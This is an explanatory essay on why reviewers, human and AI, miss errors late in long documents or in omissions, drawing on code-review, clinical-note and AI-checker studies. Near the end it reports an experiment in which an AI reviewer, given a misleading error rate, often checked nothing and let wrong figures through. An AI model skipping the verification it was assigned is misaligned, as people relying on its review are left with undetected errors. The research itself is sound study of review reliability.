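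### Whether errors are where readers look

Writers usually put important material where readers will look for it, but errors may occur elsewhere. Clinical notes offer some evidence of this mismatch. Fox and colleagues audited 565 notes from 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. The most common failures were missing or wrong allergy and medication information. The hospital physicians Brown and colleagues observed went through the medications quickly.

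Together, the two studies suggest that errors can be common in a part of the note that doctors tend to pass over, though this is an inference from separate groups of notes. The physicians in Brown's study were reading to prepare a handoff, and a doctor who has to sign an AI-written note may check the medications much more carefully. Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools commercially, which gives them an interest in showing that AI notes need checking. Their audit sorts failures by type and does not show whether AI drafts contain more errors near the beginning or the end.

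Repetition within a note can hide an error even from someone who reads the most important section closely. To test automated checkers, Fox and colleagues took notes that stated a fact twice and removed one of the statements. In 55 of 61 notes, the remaining statement was under a different heading, and in 37 it was in the assessment and plan. A doctor who concentrates on that section would see the fact and could reasonably think the note was complete, but a colleague who later looks for it in the examination section would not find it there.

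## Ways to arrange a review so that every part gets checked

Reviewers can miss an error on page 38 because they never reached the page, hurried through it, or let their minds wander. A remedy helps only if it addresses the cause. For example, showing reviewers which pages they haven't opened helps those who stop early, but not those who scroll through page 38 without paying attention.

### Putting the riskiest parts first

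If the first pages get the most attention, a simple remedy is to put the material that most needs checking first. Code review tools list files alphabetically, which has little to do with risk, so researchers have looked for better orders.

Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, tested one alternative, which puts the file with the most added or removed lines first. They applied it to past reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a programming tool made by their employer, JetBrains. Of 51,566 reviews, they used 9,475 that covered more than one file and had comments on at least one. These reviews averaged about 15 files, fewer than two of which had comments. They calculated how near the top each order would have put the commented files.

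One of their measures gives a review a score of 1 if the highest file with a comment is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The average was 0.560 with the largest change first, 0.538 in alphabetical order and 0.491 in random order. The improvement over alphabetical order was statistically significant but tiny (0.06 standard deviations). It was larger for files in the programming language Kotlin, where the score rose from 0.448 to 0.538. The two orders did not differ significantly for files that reviewers had overlooked at first and commented on only in a later round, which are the files it is most important to move up.

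Nobody reviewed code in the new order. The original reviewers saw the files alphabetically, and files near the top may have attracted comments because of their position. Bagirov and his co-authors point out that this could make the new order look less useful than it is. But a file with 300 changed lines gives reviewers more to comment on than a file with three, whether or not it contains a serious mistake. Sorting by size would put a one-line change to a password check near the bottom.

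*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a controlled experiment that had some reviewers start with the test code and others with the production code, which is the program itself. Those who started with the tests found more defects in the tests and the same proportion of defects in the production code. Moving a neglected part to the front may help without an obvious loss elsewhere, although a small loss can easily go undetected in a single experiment.

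Many developers would like to review files in an order other than alphabetical. For *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers from 182 open-source projects, most of them with more than seven years' experience. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical order optimal. More than half (57.6%) said it made them switch context more often, disrupted their reasoning and added to fatigue, and 66% wanted tools that group related files or let reviewers choose the order.

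In the survey, 63.9% were also concerned that alphabetical order might make them miss bugs. In their later paper on bug fixes, Rahman and colleagues describe the same group as expressing "concern or uncertainty", so fewer may have been worried. The researchers emailed 6,157 developers, and those who disliked the order may have been more likely to reply. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, about three-quarters of the participants denied that position had affected whether they found a particular defect. Developers may worry about file order in general without noticing its effect on their own work.

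Some reviewers already choose their own order. In *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), Rahman and colleagues looked for signs of this on GitHub and report that comments departed from alphabetical order in 44.6% of more than 23,000 pull requests. Reviewers often started with large changes, tests or files related to the pull request's description. But if everyone starts with the same interesting files, the dull ones will still come last.

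Whoever organises the review of a forty-page report could instead ask reviewers to begin with the pages where a mistake would do the most harm, such as a table of drug doses. The organiser has to identify those pages in advance, and any risky page they overlook may be read last.

### Giving reviewers different orders

Each reviewer can read only one page first, but two reviewers can start in different places. In Fregnan's experiment, reviewers found one defect 61% of the time when it was in the first file and 36% of the time when it was in the last. Suppose those rates apply to a report with one error at the beginning and one at the end, and that the reviewers' results are independent.

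If two reviewers both start on page 1, the chance that both miss an error early in the report is 0.39 × 0.39, or about 15%, and the chance that both miss one late in the report is 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%. If one of them reads the sections in reverse order, each error comes early for one reviewer and late for the other, so the chance that both miss it is 0.39 × 0.64, or 25%.

| Arrangement | Early error caught | Late error caught | Average |
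|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 61% | 36% | 48% |
| Two reviewers, same order | 85% | 59% | 72% |
| Two reviewers, opposite orders | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Changing the second reviewer's order raises the average catch rate by only three points. The gain is half the square of the gap between the two catch rates (0.25² ÷ 2 = 0.03), so it is small unless the gap is very large. But the catch rate for the late error rises by 16 points, which matters if one missed error can do serious harm. The catch rate at the beginning falls, so opposite orders are a poor choice if the worst mistakes are likely to be on page 1.

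Reviewers caught an average of 57% of early errors and 40% of late ones across Fregnan's two defects. At those rates, two independent reviewers reading in the same order would catch 81% of early errors and 64% of late ones. If they read in opposite orders, they would catch 74% of errors in either position.

Real reviewers' results are probably not independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the errors are easy, with catch rates of 85% at the beginning and 60% at the end, and half are hard, with rates of 37% and 12%. The averages are still 61% and 36%, but two reviewers who read in the same order now catch 79% of early errors and 53% of late ones. If they read in opposite orders, they catch 69% of both. A second reviewer adds less than if the results were independent, but using opposite orders still raises the lowest catch rate.

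Rotating the starting page among reviewers helps them catch errors in the middle of a report. Reading in reverse doesn't help there, since page 20 is about halfway through in either direction. Three reviewers could start on pages 1, 14 and 27, read to the end, and then go back to page 1 for any part they skipped. Each third of the report would come first for one reviewer, in the middle for another and last for the third. If each reviewer caught 30% of the errors in the middle of their reading (an invented figure, since Fregnan's experiment tested only the ends), three reviewers using the same order would catch 94% of errors in the first third, 66% in the middle and 74% in the last. With rotation, they would catch about 83% in every third.

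Rotation also changes which contradictions are easy to notice. Someone who starts on page 1 reads the survey's sample size on page 5 and the conflicting number thirty pages later, on page 35. Someone who starts on page 21 reads page 35 first and reaches page 5 ten pages later. But that reader sees pages 15 and 25 thirty pages apart instead of ten.

Having reviewers read the parts in different orders can also make their joint verdict fairer. In the earlier belief-adjustment example, the two orders led to final opinions of 0.375 and 0.625, which average 0.5. For order effects to cancel in this way, reviewers should write down their opinions before discussing the report, because otherwise the first to speak may influence the rest.

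Rotating reviewers' starting points suits reports whose sections can be understood separately. Someone who starts on page 27 may not understand a term that page 12 defines. Reviewers could all read the definitions first, which takes little time, but if they all started with the summary, it could give them the same wrong expectation. A reviewer who works alone can start in a different place in each new report so that the same section doesn't always come last, but each report will still have a section that gets checked less carefully.

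### Splitting the document

Splitting a report into separate assignments gives each part its own beginning. Short assignments may also get more careful attention. In some experiments, people's minds wandered more when they saw more text at once. The programmers in Baum's experiment spent far more time per line on a small change than on large ones.

In the experiment behind *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, 28 developers and students reviewed changes to a small arcade game. Half of them got a new feature and an unrelated reorganisation of existing code in one pull request, and half got them in two. Splitting the changes led people to report fewer false problems, but it didn't help them find more defects. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Everyone reviewed the same total amount in one session, so the experiment doesn't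 show what would happen if people took a break or passed half of the work to someone else.

The paper cites a 2015 study by Tao and Kim in which students did better on review tasks, in about the same time, when a program had separated unrelated changes. Separating material by subject therefore seems to help people understand it, at least for some tasks, even if it doesn't reliably help them find defects.

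Dividing a report between two people might catch more errors. If a reviewer's catch rate falls steadily from 61% to 36% over forty pages, one reviewer would catch about 48% of the errors, while two reviewers reading twenty pages each would catch about 55%. This assumes that the decline comes from how much a person has already read, which Fregnan's experiment doesn't establish.

Neither person would then see both page 5 and page 35, so neither could notice that the sample sizes conflict. Someone would have to compare the figures, names and definitions that recur across the parts. Rahman and colleagues similarly warn against splitting a code change so finely that reviewers lose the context they need.

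Organisers can also ask for a verdict on each part, so that reviewers have to form an opinion of even a late page such as page 38. Similarly, people who had to say every trait word aloud no longer gave the first ones extra weight. But if reviewers keep revising one overall opinion as they read, they may give too much weight to the last parts (a recency effect).

Reviewers can avoid some position effects by rating each section separately and combining the ratings with weights they chose before reading. With equal weights, ratings of 8, 6 and 3 average 5.7 in any order. The ratings may still depend on reading order, since an ordinary section can look poor after an excellent one. An average can also hide a fatal mistake, so a report with a dangerous dose on one page should fail however good the other pages are.

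### Checklists and coverage displays

A coverage display shows reviewers which pages or files they have opened. In the first section's example, four of the ten reviewers stopped before page 38. If a display had led them to continue, and they had found the error at the same rate as the other six, five of the ten would have found it instead of three.

Rahman and colleagues propose several such displays for code review. These would mark files as opened, reviewed, commented on or untouched, and warn a team when all the comments are in a few files. They also suggest a checklist for each file. They base these ideas on the way comments thin out in large pull requests, but did not test any of them.

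*Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) presents a working prototype of a guide that takes reviewers through the changes before the review starts, to discourage them from skipping files. Three people tried the early versions, and five others tried a later one. Eight people are enough to find confusing parts of a design, but too few to measure whether a guide helps reviewers catch more errors.

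These tools record what people opened or ticked, not what they understood. A display of ticks could even do harm if colleagues took it as proof of a careful review. Reviewers could also write down something from each page, such as its main figure, which would be harder to do without reading but would add time to every page.

A checklist can direct attention to particular mistakes as well as particular places. "Does the sample size match the one on page 5?" gives a reviewer a more exact task than "Is this page accurate?" A checklist is also one of the few ways to prompt a search for missing information, because an item such as "allergies" stays on the list even when the clinical note doesn't mention them. But a checklist covers only the problems its writer thought of, and reviewers who concentrate on the listed items may pay less attention to everything else.

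### Position and omissions in AI checkers

AI systems can check every page of a report without getting tired, but an error's position can still affect whether they find it. In 2023, Nelson Liu and others reported in *Lost in the Middle* that language models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long input. The models they tested are now old, and answering a question from a passage is a different task from finding a mistake in it.

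In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, a newer benchmark that tests error detection directly, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. The errors ranged from impossible dates to growth figures that contradicted a table elsewhere in the document. The researchers compared how well nine models, or versions of models, detected errors at the beginning, middle and end of the documents.

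| Model (selected) | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-14B without step-by-step reasoning | 9.3 | 12.0 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.6 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| Average of all nine | 7.1 | 6.5 | 10.4 |

He and colleagues conclude that errors in the middle are the hardest to detect and compare this with primacy and recency in people. Their results support a weaker claim. Six of the nine models scored lowest in the middle, but GPT-3.5-turbo scored highest there. The average score was only slightly lower in the middle than at the beginning, and the clearer difference was the higher score at the end. The researchers also did not test the same error in different positions, so the errors in the middle may have been harder to detect wherever they appeared.

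The nine models in the comparison of positions were all small or old. The benchmark also includes GPT-4o and, for a small set of English documents, GPT-5, but neither is in that comparison. The results are therefore a poor guide to the systems reviewers would use in late 2026. A team can test its own checker by planting the same error at the beginning, middle and end of a document. It can also rerun the checker with the sections in a different order, as with human reviewers.

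Splitting a document doesn't clearly help AI checkers either. He's team tested five of the smaller models on whole and split documents, and scored them with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. The best whole-document method had an average F1 of 30.6%, compared with 28.9% for the best split-document method. The researchers had designed many of the errors to span distant passages, which a model can't compare if it sees one piece at a time.

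Omissions are a bigger problem for AI checkers than position. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes, identical except for one planted error, and had AI judges compare each note with the transcript of the consultation. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the correct one, where guessing would give 0.5. Results for eight versions of the judge ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered information, but from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

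It helped to have the AI system first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and gave false alarms on 6.2% of the complete ones. A more cautious version flagged 24.6%, with false alarms on 2.7%. Both usually failed when the same fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Rewording the instructions or having several judges vote did not produce usable detection.

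This is a partial remedy, since the better version still missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions. It also requires a source that contains the missing information. A reviewer who has only the finished report can use it only for facts that should be there according to another page or a standard checklist.

### When a second checker finds something new

Suppose a reviewer finds 60 of 100 errors and an AI checker finds 70. If the AI checker finds everything the reviewer found and ten more, the two find 70 together. If it finds all 40 errors the reviewer missed, they find all 100. If their misses are independent, it finds 28 of those 40, for a total of 88. How much a checker adds to a review therefore depends on how many of the reviewer's missed errors it catches, which is hard to predict from its overall catch rate.

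*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows how much misses can overlap. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested eleven AI systems or settings. The best, GPT-5.5 with a high level of reasoning, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the eleven caught 93 and missed seven. If their misses had been independent, each error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of escaping all eleven, so even one uncaught error would have been surprising.

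The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the systems flagged its absence. Running the general-purpose models three times turned up no additional errors. A person with a checklist may help more with omissions than another AI system, since physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors.

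Pooling also creates more reading. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors. All eleven systems together made about 3,600 comments, or more than 360 per paper before duplicates were removed. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were wrong, and some may identify real problems in the original papers. Someone still has to go through them, and a list of 360 comments is a long document whose last items may get little attention. An AI system decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions, so the counts of errors found are approximate.

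Different models miss different errors, even with the same instructions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems reported in the original papers were false alarms. Mathematics was the main source of these false alarms.

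Giving an automated checker tools can reduce the overlap between the errors it misses and the errors a person misses. On the astrophysics papers, a system that had to open the cited sources found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Zubeldia and colleagues built this system themselves. Its advantage disappeared on the machine learning papers, perhaps because the other models' training already covered that literature. Few human reviewers open every source, so a checker that does is more likely to catch what they miss than one that reads the paper much as they do.

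People and AI checkers may also differ in their false alarms. In the financial benchmark, two finance students read 100 of the documents. They found 61% of the simple errors and about 44% of those that required financial knowledge or reasoning, and at least 83% of their flags were correct. GPT-4o found more errors in all three categories, but most of its flags were wrong, partly because the benchmark also required it to identify the right type of error. This suggests having the AI checker find possible errors and a person decide which are real. The students' results don't show how well people would sort a long list of mostly false alarms.

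A reviewer who sees the AI checker's comments before reading the report may check only the passages they mention and trust the rest. Reading the report first keeps the reviewer's judgement independent of the comments, but it saves less time.

### How much checking is worth the time

Every remedy so far costs time, and some drafts don't justify it. Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, offers a way to calculate how much checking pays in *Counting the Bandages*. In his model, a draft contains at most one important error, and a reviewer decides beforehand how long to look for it. The chance of finding an existing error within a given time is:

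chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−checking time ÷ average search time)

Each extra minute finds less than the one before, because the reviewer has already found the error in many of the drafts that had one. Another minute is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of later trouble on average. Solving for the point where the two are equal gives:

break-even rate = average search time ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing it now)

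best checking time = average search time × ln(error rate ÷ break-even rate)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to fix, but causes 600 minutes of work if the reviewer misses it. The break-even rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. Below that rate, checking takes more time than it saves.

| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error left after checking |
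|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |

A better AI system therefore makes the work faster but not more accurate, because the reviewer checks less as the drafts improve. This holds until the system's error rate falls below the break-even rate. To let fewer errors through, the organiser would have to make errors easier to find, for example by putting the source next to each figure. The exact numbers depend on Lijo's assumptions about how people search, which he did not test on people.

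Older research by Koopman, which Lijo cites, gives a rule for dividing a search between several places. The searcher should spend time only where the target is likely enough to be, and should leave every searched place with the same chance of containing something missed. In a review of a long document, this means that pages 2 and 38 should end up equally likely to contain a missed mistake, if a mistake on either would do equal harm. A page that is more likely to contain errors, or whose errors are harder to find, needs more time wherever it is.

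This formula also shows roughly how much extra time a late page needs. Fregnan's reviewers found 57% of the defects in 8.6 minutes on the first file and 40% in 6.1 minutes on the last. The formula predicts that they would have found about 45% in the first file if they had searched it for only 6.1 minutes. Less time could thus account for about 12 points of the 17-point drop in the catch rate. To find 57% in the last file, they would have needed about ten minutes.

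These are rough estimates from group averages. Reviewers stop to write a comment when they find a defect, so some of the extra minutes on the first file may come from finding more defects there. Still, setting a minimum time for the last section is a simple remedy to try before adding a second reviewer.

Lijo tested part of his model on an AI reviewer, not people. The reviewer checked short briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up each figure in the companies' filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it usually checked either all the figures or none, and switched near the rate at which a full check would save as much time as it took.

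In another test, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the AI reviewer that only 3% did. It then looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures than when it knew the true rate, and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. Telling it to treat the 3% rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that instruction, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. An AI reviewer that follows the costs in its instructions may behave quite differently from a person, so the experiment doesn't show that people would make the same mistake.

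The model does show why it is safer to underestimate an AI system than to overestimate it. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are can lose about 34 minutes per draft, mostly to the later effects of missed errors. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes to unnecessary checking.

Reviewers can learn the true error rate only by checking drafts thoroughly and counting the errors. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, they would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. A team that wants to stop reading the last ten pages of its AI-written reports would need a similar record for those pages, because a good record on the opening pages is not evidence that page 38 is accurate.
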